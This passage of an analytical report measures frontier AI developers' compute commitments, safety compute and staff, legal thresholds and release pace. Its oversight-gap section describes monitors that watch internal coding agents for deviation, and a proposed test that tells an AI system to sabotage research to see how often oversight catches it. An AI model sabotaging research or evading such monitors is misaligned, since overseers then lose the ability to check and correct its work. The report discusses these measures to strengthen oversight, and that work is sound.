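| $782bn–$807bn | The same seven, plus estimated payments for two further deals |
| $895.4bn | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, 2 November |
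| $900.9bn | Anthropic's updated total, 10 November |

The $518bn comes from a prospectus seen by Reuters, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). About 80% of it was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The figure of over $600bn has weaker support. It comes from Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026), a commentary on a draft that The Wall Street Journal had reviewed. The commentary also says Anthropic was negotiating for up to $150bn more. The Journal's own count, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, is around $450bn but covers only cloud computing agreements.

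The public S-1 left the total blank, so reporters added up the contracts. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives a total of $637bn for the deals with Broadcom ($161.2bn), SpaceXAI ($120.5bn), Google ($114.5bn), Amazon ($110bn), Microsoft ($44.9bn), Nscale ($44.6bn) and Lambda ($41.3bn). Tom's Hardware counts the same seven deals and adds $125bn to $150bn for further capacity on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and about $20bn for chips from AMD, which brings the total to as much as $807bn. Both additions are estimates of what Anthropic may end up paying.

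Anthropic's own total of $895.4bn is larger but uses a narrower definition. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that this total excludes $150bn to $175bn in potential payments under arrangements without a fixed dollar commitment. Judging by their size, these are probably the same TPU and AMD deals. Including them would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

Some of the growth is clearly real. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55bn at the end of 2025 to $265.6bn at the end of June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and its leases that had not yet begun rose from about $50bn to $321bn, according to Hindustan Times. The purchase commitments exclude equipment leases, so the two can be added. Together they rose from roughly $105bn to $587bn in six months.

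Even a correct total is a poor forecast of how much compute Anthropic will use. The SpaceXAI contract runs into 2029 and counts for up to $120.5bn, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Seven months at the full rate of $3.1bn a month, from December 2026 to June 2027, would cost about $22bn. Anthropic expects to incur about half of the $895.4bn before December 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The most informative figure is the $70.7bn that Observer reports is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the $69.8bn that The Tech Portal takes from the earlier amendment. Four quarters at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 would cost $39.6bn, so the contracts imply that compute use will grow by nearly 80% if payments rise in proportion to use.

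These commitments are mainly a financial risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a company that misjudges the growth in demand by a year could go bankrupt. This is a risk in the broad sense of ISO 31000, but it affects public safety only through the pressure it puts on the company. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269.4bn whether or not it uses the compute, so pausing a training run would save none of that money. It could use the chips to serve customers instead, since it says their demand exceeds its available compute. Anthropic needs revenue to meet the commitments, which could lead it to release a new model sooner or simply to sell more of an existing one. An analyst can't tell from the size of the commitments which of these it will do.

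### OpenAI and the other developers

Outsiders have to piece together figures for private companies from incomplete information. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, did this for OpenAI in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025). Epoch AI took OpenAI's total spending from press reports about the company's finances, then estimated the cost of training each released model from the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price per chip. For example, a hypothetical run on 50,000 chips for 100 days at $2.50 per chip-hour would cost $300m.

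Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7bn on compute in 2024, of which about $2bn went to running models for users and $5bn to research and development. Only a minority of the $5bn went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The research share in this estimate is 71%, close to the 66% minimum for Anthropic in 2026. The years and categories differ, but both figures suggest that frontier developers use most of their compute to build models. They also show that it is risky to infer a company's research compute from its published models, since most of that compute does not produce a published model.

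The evidence on OpenAI for 2025 is less direct. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarises an audited statement made public by the journalist Ed Zitron. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07bn and costs of $34bn, and close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft less than about $17bn for compute, and possibly much less, because it also shares revenue with Microsoft. Its total compute bill also includes other suppliers. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $7.33bn in the same year.

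Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories belong to much larger companies that do not publish separate compute accounts for them. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported capital spending of $91.4bn for 2025, and Meta reported $72.2bn. Both totals include data centres for search, advertising, video and other services. Capital spending is also hard to compare with rent. If one company buys $10bn of chips that last five years and another rents identical chips for $2bn a year, the buyer appears to spend five times as much in the first year, although both have the same compute.

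Chip ownership is also a misleading guide to how much compute a developer uses. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, said in 2025 that its first site in Memphis had about 200,000 GPUs, the processors most companies use for AI. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has since agreed to rent Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic, and Google supplies Anthropic with TPUs. Anyone who counts chips by owner will therefore credit SpaceXAI and Google with compute that Anthropic uses to train or run Claude.

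The Chinese developer Z.ai spent about RMB 1.1bn ($160m) on compute for research and development in the first half of 2025, according to the prospectus for its January 2026 listing in Hong Kong. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, announced in February 2025 that it would invest RMB 380bn ($53bn) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that it took 2.79 million GPU-hours to train one model, or $5.6m at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek states that this excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments. The French developer Mistral announced in June 2025 that it would start its own computing service with 18,000 Nvidia chips.

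| Company | Best available figure | What it measures | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $18.8bn, January–September 2026 | All compute and infrastructure | Exact research share |
| OpenAI | About $7bn, 2024 (Epoch AI); under about $17bn, 2025 | Total compute in 2024; payments to Microsoft for compute in 2025 | Complete total for 2025; any figure for 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | None; Alphabet spent $91.4bn, 2025 | Capital spending of the parent company | DeepMind's own use |
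| Meta | $72.2bn, 2025 | Capital spending of the whole company | Share for AI models |
| xAI | About 200,000 GPUs, 2025 | Chips at one site | Spending; chips rented to others |
| Z.ai | About $160m, first half of 2025 | Compute within research and development | Serving costs; later periods |
| Alibaba | $53bn over three years from 2025 | Planned investment in cloud and AI | Share for Qwen |
| DeepSeek | $5.6m, 2024 | One training run at an assumed price | All other research; later models |
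| Mistral | 18,000 chips, announced 2025 | Planned first stage of a computing service | Spending; share for its own models |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies because they cover different things. Anthropic's $18.8bn, over 3,000 times DeepSeek's $5.6m, covers everything the company did in nine months, while DeepSeek's figure covers a single training run. Anthropic and Z.ai are the only companies in the table with published accounts that show compute separately, and they published them because they were preparing to sell shares.

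### The share of compute that goes to safety

In Gan's model, the safety share distinguished two developers with identical compute and pace, but very few real figures exist. Anthropic put its own share at about 6% of research compute in 2026. If that share held for all $5.93bn it spent on research compute in the first half of the year, about $356m went to safety research, or 4% of its total compute spending.

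The 6% is unreliable because it comes from best-effort labels for a single week of use. Suppose safety experiments use 6 units of compute every week. In a week when a large training run brings research compute to 100 units, the safety share is 6%. Without the run, research compute might be 50 units and the safety share 12%, even though the company's effort on safety hasn't changed. A figure for a whole year would remove this problem, but it would still depend on who applied the labels and by what rule.

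The meaning of a compute percentage depends on the total it is measured against, as a promise by OpenAI shows. In July 2023 the company set up a team for "superalignment", meaning research on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over the next four years. The 20% referred to a fixed stock, though many people remember it as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023. The team would receive 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the company was using 400 units a year by the fourth year, it could keep its promise while giving the team only 1.25% of that year's compute.

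OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. That month, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) cited people familiar with the team who said that it had never received the promised amount and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. They also said that nobody had told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. The public could not check the pledge while it was in force, and learned of the shortfall only because people left and talked about it.

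*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) sets a more ambitious target, calling on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% can't be compared directly with this target because it is a share of compute, and a research budget also includes salaries. If a $100 research budget has $70 for compute and $30 for staff, 6% of the compute is $4.20. If half of the staff budget also goes to safety, the total is $19.20, or 19% of the budget. To reach a third, the company would have to put almost its entire staff on safety or raise the compute share. Anthropic is probably below the target, but nobody outside the company can calculate by how much.

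Safety research often can't be separated from capability research, though all of these figures assume it can. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer, grew partly out of work on making AI systems follow human intentions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The method made models less likely to produce toxic text and also good enough to sell, so a developer could reasonably count the compute it used as safety, capability or both.

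Tests for dangerous abilities raise the same difficulty. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, evaluators try to get the best performance out of it, and what they learn can help the company build a better hacking or coding tool. Some safety benchmarks are also hard to separate from capability. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared scores on safety benchmarks with a general measure of capability across many models and found that several of the benchmarks correlated strongly with it. Those benchmarks lack what Campbell and Fiske called discriminant validity, because they don't clearly distinguish safety from general capability. If a developer uses compute to raise such scores, it might record that compute as safety work even when the main effect is to make the model more capable.

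Safety work can also be hidden in the accounts. Many developers run a second, smaller model that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. This filter runs whenever a customer uses the product, so its compute probably appears under serving costs and not in the safety share of research compute. If a company cut its safety research and doubled its filtering, its published safety share would fall, but its residual risk could rise or fall. The published share would be more credible if the developer disclosed how it classifies projects and let an outside auditor check a sample.

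### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators use compute more confidently than analysts do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This presumption concerns only the model's hazard. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in this class, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. Developers of models in the class must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

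As a rule of thumb, training compute for the usual kind of language model is about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, which makes the threshold easy to apply. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any given token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute. More efficient designs lower the compute needed for a given hazard, so more capable models fall below a fixed threshold each year.

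Post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from its main body of text, weakens the link again. Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques such as fine-tuning and teaching a model to use tools. Most improved performance on relevant tests by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, describes how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn its V3 model into one that reasons at length before it answers. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 39% to 80%. DeepSeek later put the cost of this stage at $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6m for V3.

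Distillation goes further by passing abilities from one model to another. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on answers written by a strong "teacher". In the same paper, DeepSeek trained a student with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, and it scored 73% on AIME. A model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, without a teacher, scored 47%. The student acquired skills that had taken far more compute to produce in the teacher. A company that distils a rival's model doesn't perform the teacher's training computation, so its own compute understates what its model can do.

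One response is to count compute from more stages of development. The AI Act's measure of cumulative compute includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a separate rule for models distilled from a frontier model, which covered them if the compute used to train them cost more than $5m. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model probably cost far less than that.

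### Triggers based on spending or revenue

Another response is to regulate companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for triggers based on a developer's characteristics, such as its spending on AI research. They point out that some dangers come from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and uses its models internally, and that thresholds for individual models capture these dangers poorly. Distillation also weakens company-based triggers less, because a company that spends billions on research is covered however small its latest model is. However, these triggers don't cover a small company that distils a dangerous model cheaply.

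The version of the RAISE Act passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100m on compute for frontier models. The amended version replaced this with a $500m revenue threshold, in line with California's SB 53 (2025). SB 53 applies its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenue above $500m in the previous year. Revenue is easy to audit, and the threshold spares start-ups and universities the cost of compliance, but revenue is a weak sign of danger because it depends on how well a company sells its products.

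Anthropic's accounts show how a spending test could cover a developer that a revenue test leaves out. Its revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6bn, so it was about $380m in 2024. A $500m revenue test would have left the company out that year, although it was already selling models that competed with OpenAI's best. Its compute and infrastructure spending tripled to $7.33bn in 2025, which implies about $2.4bn in 2024. That suggests a $100m spending test would have covered it, even if most of the money went on things other than frontier training. A developer that raises billions from investors and sells nothing, as Safe Superintelligence did in its first years, could stay below a revenue threshold indefinitely.

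Spending tests are also hard to apply because someone has to decide what to count. If a law counts all compute, a company can exceed the limit just by gaining customers for a model that has not changed. Counting only research gives companies an incentive to record research as serving customers or internal use. The regulator would then need the split between research and other compute, which Anthropic left out of its S-1, and the power to check it.

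## Counts of safety staff and researchers

Employees are easier to observe than compute. They post job profiles, put their names on research papers and sometimes explain in public why they resigned. Outsiders can therefore try to count a developer's safety staff without its cooperation, though the counts vary widely with the method.

### Ways of counting safety staff

The most direct way to count safety staff is to ask developers, as the Future of Life Institute did in a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The survey asked them to describe each team that works mainly on technical safety research and give its approximate number of full-time technical staff. Five of the nine companies the Institute graded returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+" for its Safety Center. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named two. The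 published results show no answer from Google DeepMind.

Even Z.ai's number doesn't quite fit the Institute's question, which was about research in areas such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and the control of AI systems. Z.ai describes its centre's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The centre would not count on a strict reading of the question.

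Insiders' counts of safety staff at the same company can differ several-fold. In August 2024 Fortune quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that departures had reduced the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most work) from about 30 to about 16. In November Lilian Weng, who was leaving as a head of safety at OpenAI, wrote that its Safety Systems team had over 80 members. Both could be right, because Kokotajlo was counting people who worked on long-term risks, while Weng's team included product managers and policy experts and dealt largely with current products. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees at the time, so safety staff made up about 0.9% of the company by his count and at least 4.7% by hers.

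Outsiders can also gather headcounts and hiring trends from LinkedIn, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. LinkedIn is more useful for counting total staff than safety staff, because OpenAI and Anthropic give many technical employees the same title, "Member of Technical Staff", whatever they work on. A search for "safety" misses safety researchers with that title and includes people who moderate content or investigate fraud.

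Counting authors on safety papers avoids relying on job titles but can give a misleading count of safety staff. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022), which describes how Anthropic trained a model to be harmless using feedback from another model, has 51 authors, including the chief executive. Anthropic had around 40 employees in total in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). The company grew before the paper appeared that December, but an analyst who counted authors would still have classed a large part of it as safety staff. Author lists can also include people from other organisations, and they leave out anyone whose work stays internal.

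Counting safety papers instead of their authors measures only the output a company chooses to publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, an average of less than one per company per month. A developer that kept all its safety research secret would fall to zero on this measure even if just as many people were still doing the research.

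### Total staff and safety staff by company

Total headcounts are more reliable, at least for companies that file accounts. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Earlier figures are rougher. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, gives 1,097 employees for 2025, a 471% increase since 2022 by its account. That implies about 192 employees in 2022, nearly five times the 40 or so that Anthropic announced in April of that year. Fast hiring later in 2022 may explain part of the gap.

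Figures for other developers come from filings and press reports. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Alphabet and Meta publish totals for the whole group, but CNBC reported in October 2025 that Meta's AI laboratory had just under 3,000 people after cutting about 600 jobs. Z.ai's prospectus lists 883 employees in June 2025, including 657 in research and development.

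| Company | Total staff | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 5,300, September 2026 | No number; names four teams |
| OpenAI | About 4,500, March 2026 | About 16 (August 2024, AGI safety) or over 80 (November 2024, Safety Systems) |
| Google DeepMind | Only Alphabet's total, about 190,000, end of 2025 | No number |
| Meta | About 79,000, end of 2025; just under 3,000 in its AI laboratory | No number; names two teams |
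| Z.ai | 883, June 2025 | 10 or more, 2026, product safety |
| xAI | No separate figure | No evidence of a meaningful team, according to the Future of Life Institute |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the survey. Z.ai is the only company in the table with figures from roughly the same period for both columns, and they put safety staff at no less than 1.1% of its workforce. These data cannot be used to rank the companies, but they show that most leading developers do not publish a count of their safety staff, which their personnel departments could probably produce in a day.

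A published count of safety staff would still need to be compared with total headcount. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, 60 of whom work on safety. Over the next year, its total staff doubles to 2,000 and its safety staff grows to 90. The developer could truthfully announce its largest safety team ever, even though the share of its staff working on safety had fallen from 6% to 4.5%.

The result changes again if most of the new employees work in sales. Say the developer had 500 researchers at the start, including the 60 on safety, and has 700 at the end, including the 90. Safety's share of research staff has risen from 12% to 12.9%. This share is probably better for judging priorities, because sales staff do not make a model more dangerous the way researchers do, but it is harder to obtain. The choice of share matters a great deal for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its total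 staff grew almost fivefold between the 2025 figure and September 2026, so its safety staff would have had to grow as much just to keep the same share of the total.

### Embedded staff, team names and authority

Some safety work happens outside safety teams. An engineer in a product group may spend most of the week building a filter for dangerous requests, and a count by team will miss that work. Chan and colleagues recommend counting researchers by team and excluding people who build products on top of existing models, so their measure could miss this engineer too. A developer that puts safety engineers in every product group may look worse than one that keeps them in a separate department, even if its products are safer.

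Team names are also a poor guide to who does safety research. OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. "Alignment" in AI research usually means getting a model to pursue the goals people intend, but this team of six or seven people mainly helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI moved its members to other work, described the change as routine reorganisation, and made the team's leader its chief futurist. An analyst relying on team names would have recorded the loss of an alignment team, although the change probably had little effect on technical safety research.

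Headcount also doesn't measure how much authority a safety team has over releases. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the company's most serious risks. The institute also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. It would help to count how many times a year a safety team asked for a delay or a change, and how often it got one. Few requests would be ambiguous, since the team might have had nothing to object to, but many refused requests would be strong evidence of risk-taking.

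### Departures and reassignments

Resignations attract attention because the people who leave know things that outsiders don't. The best-known case is the break-up of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024. Besides complaining about compute, Jan Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research. If so, the number of people officially working on superalignment fell by more than the amount of work did, although the later departures Kokotajlo described suggest that much of the work ended too.

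Leike, who accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, joined Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, did the same three months later, but he said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and was not leaving for lack of support. He described OpenAI's leaders as very committed to the field. A count of departures gives the two men equal weight despite their conflicting accounts of OpenAI's commitment to safety.

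Later departures are equally mixed evidence. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. He criticized the race between laboratories and said that none of them had solved alignment, so his resignation is weak evidence that OpenAI takes more risk than its rivals. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that he had seen himself, the company and society face pressure to set aside what matters most. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.

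Pay may also explain why people leave safety teams. Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152bn in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. That is about $595,000 per person for six months, based on the 5,300 people it employed in September, though it probably had fewer staff throughout that half-year. When rivals pay that much, many people change jobs without any disagreement over safety. A move from one developer's safety team to another's also makes the first company look worse and the second look better, even though the industry has the same number of safety staff.

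Comparing safety staff with other employees can help separate these explanations. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had kept 67% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic. At OpenAI's rate, a group of 30 would lose about 10 people in two years. Kokotajlo estimated that the safety group lost about 14, most of them within several months. The comparison is rough, because SignalFire looked only at recent hires and Kokotajlo's numbers are one person's estimate, but it suggests that the labour market does not fully explain the departures. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

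Departing employees' statements are also incomplete. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements meant that former employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms only after Vox published them. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. When a company restricts criticism in this way, quiet exits are not evidence that all is well. A resignation is most informative when the person makes a specific claim that others can check, as Leike did about compute.

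Companies also move staff to safety work. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, equivalent to 2.8% of its staff in September 2026. This is a substantial increase in safety staff if security counts as safety, but no increase if only alignment research does. Security does bear on catastrophic risk, since whoever steals a model can remove its safeguards, but reliability is partly about keeping the service running for customers. The transfer could reflect greater caution, a need to fix security that had fallen behind a fast-growing business, or both. Either way, Anthropic gave up product work to make it, so it is better evidence of priorities than renaming an existing team.

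### When AI does the work

A headcount measures labour only if people do the work. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of that year as in 2024. Lines of code are a crude measure of output, and much of this code may be of little value, but one engineer in 2026 clearly does not represent the same amount of work as one in 2024.

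Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects. The simplest is the number and seniority of researchers. A falling number could mean that AI has replaced some of them, and would also leave fewer people to check what AI does. However, they warn that headcount also depends on funding, the labour market and changes of strategy. They add that it may stay high or even rise until automation is nearly complete, because people become more valuable while some essential tasks still depend on them. Anthropic's growth is consistent with this, as its staff multiplied while Claude took over most of the coding.

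Automation can also make safety's share of headcount a misleading measure of its share of the labour. Suppose a developer has 900 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers. AI tools triple the capability researchers' output but raise the safety researchers' output by only half, perhaps because progress in safety is harder to measure and therefore to automate. The capability researchers now do the work of 2,700 people and the safety researchers do the work of 150. Safety's share of headcount is still 10%, but its share of the labour has fallen to 5.3%. If the tools helped safety researchers more, headcount would understate safety's share of the labour. Chan and colleagues suggest regular staff surveys that compare the speed-up on safety teams with that on other teams, although people often misjudge how much time AI saves them.

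A second metric is how researchers spend their time. Software would sort the activity on their screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI systems and reviewing AI output, and the company would report the average share of time for each. This would distinguish a safety researcher who spends 30 hours a week checking AI-written experiments from one who spends 30 hours in meetings. The software could not detect thinking done away from the screen or measure how carefully someone reads, and employees may reasonably object to it.

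The third is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100%

The share should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do. It also rises when a company does a larger training run or chips become more expensive, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading it alongside data on how the company uses its compute. The share can mislead if it is calculated from the costs of the whole company. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3bn and an operating loss of $693m for the first half of 2026, which implies total operating costs of about $17.0bn. Compute and infrastructure made up 53% of those costs, down from 71% in the first half of 2025. This company-wide ratio fell even though Claude came to write nearly all of Anthropic's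 code during that year.

The ratio fell because it includes non-research costs, such as sales, that grew faster than compute spending. A ratio for research alone could be quite different. If half of Anthropic's personnel expenses went to research staff, and at least $5.93bn of its compute spending went to training, research and internal use, the capital share in early 2026 would be about 79% before other research costs. Counting all personnel expenses as research would lower it to 65%. Anthropic could replace this range with an exact figure. Chan and colleagues consider the metric highly feasible because companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes.

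### The oversight gap

The metrics matter for risk mainly because someone has to check the work that AI does. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI output for errors. They then define a gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Even an accurate count of safety staff measures only part of a developer's capacity for oversight, and it is weak evidence of how much oversight takes place. A developer may employ enough experts to review every important experiment and still skip the reviews to save time.

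Automation can widen or narrow the gap. It frees researchers from routine tasks, and AI systems leave detailed logs that people or other AI systems can inspect. But it also produces far more work to check, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. If Anthropic's engineers had the same hours to review each other's code as in 2024, each line would get about a 45th of the review time it got then.

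Anthropic has said that it has about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) running at once. If that many ran around the clock, they would work about 5 million hours a week. The company's 5,300 employees work about 212,000 hours a week at 40 hours each, which makes about 24 agent-hours for every human hour. Even if every employee spent five hours a week checking agents, each hour of checking would have to cover about 190 hours of agent work. An agent-hour isn't equivalent to a human hour, and many agents probably do trivial or repetitive tasks that need little checking. But doubling the safety staff would barely change the ratio.

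Much of the checking therefore has to be automatic. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it uses one of its most capable models to monitor its internal coding agents. It said the monitor reads the agents' full conversations, reasoning and actions, and raises an alert when an agent seems to depart from what the user wanted. Such a system may do the work of thousands of reviewers, but a count of safety staff would not include it. Its value depends on how often it misses something. Chan and colleagues propose testing this by instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and recording how many attempts the company's oversight catches.

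For real work, they suggest that companies randomly sample AI output and record any defects, how serious they are, when someone found them and how much review the output had received. If defects become more common while the amount of review stays the same, the need for oversight has probably grown. A list of the actions AI systems are allowed to take without human approval, such as starting a training run or changing production code, would help show the stakes, although written permissions may differ from practice.

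Companies would report nearly all of these figures themselves, and could understate automation if they feared government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations collect some of the data under standard rules, and that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive metrics. They think researcher headcount is the only metric in this section that third parties can already estimate from public sources. It is also the metric whose meaning automation changes most directly.

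## Release records and time spent on testing

Release dates are easier to collect than compute or staff figures, because developers publicise new models. Calculating a release pace from them is harder, because an analyst has to decide which models count. The table below includes a model if its developer offered it to the public or to ordinary paying customers as a new top model for general use. This rule excludes cheaper and faster versions, specialised models, and models open only to selected organisations. For Anthropic, it covers the company's two most capable product lines, Fable and Opus.

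| Developer | Releases | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (7 August 2025), GPT-5.2 (11 December), GPT-5.4 (5 March 2026), GPT-5.5 (23 April), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) | 126, 84, 49, 77, 56, 75 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.1 (5 August 2025), Opus 4.5 (24 November), Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026), Opus 4.7 and 4.8 (by early June), Fable 5 (9 June), Opus 5 (24 July), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Fable 5.2 (9 November) | 111, 73, then three releases in 124 days, then 45, 39, 21, 48 |
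| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February 2026), Gemini 4 Argon (13 October), Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November) | 93, 236, 28 |
| Meta | Muse Spark (8 April 2026), a further model in July | 368 from Llama 4 (5 April 2025) to Muse Spark |
| xAI | Grok 4 (July 2025), Grok 4.1 (November), Grok 4.5 (mid-2026), Grok 4.6 (12 August 2026) | – |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 (July 2025), GLM-4.6 (September), GLM-4.7 (December), GLM-5 (February 2026), GLM-5.3 (by September) | – |
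| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max (September 2025), Qwen3.5 (February 2026), Qwen4-Max (16 November) | – |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 (August 2025), V3.2 (December), V4 (2026) | – |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | – |

Anthropic's *Announcements* gives the date of Fable 5.2. The other dates for October and November 2026 come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog's round-up of the vendors' announcements. The last five rows list only the main releases and give no intervals. These developers publish so many previews and variants that an interval would mostly reflect which ones the analyst left out.

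Developers also tend to release models close together. OpenAI, Meta and xAI all released models in one week of July 2026, according to Euronews' *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week* (2026), and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did so within ten days in November. With nine developers releasing this often, some clusters will occur by chance. But if companies launch early because a rival is about to announce a model, the time between a company's releases partly reflects the rival's schedule.

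### How the counting rule changes the pace

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, Anthropic released a new top model every 38 days on average. OpenAI averaged 78 days from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so Anthropic appears twice as fast. If only Fable models are counted, Anthropic's intervals are 84 and 69 days, an average of 77, which is about the same as OpenAI's. Including a cheaper model lowers Anthropic's average instead. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) is dated 30 June, which splits the 45 days between Fable 5 and Opus 5 into intervals of 21 and 24 days.

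| Average days between releases | Narrow count | Count in the first table | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 392 (whole-number versions only) | 78 | 56 (adding GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 77 (Fable only) | 38 | 31 (adding Sonnet 5) |

The rule also affects trends. In the first table, OpenAI's first three intervals average 86 days and its last three average 69, so the company seems to have sped up. Most of the apparent speed-up comes from the 126 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in that interval, on 12 November 2025, but presented it largely as a more conversational ChatGPT. It also released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. If both count, the first four intervals average 53 days and the last four average 64, so OpenAI seems to have slowed down. An analyst who counts those two should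 probably also count GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from autumn 2026, which makes the trend flat.

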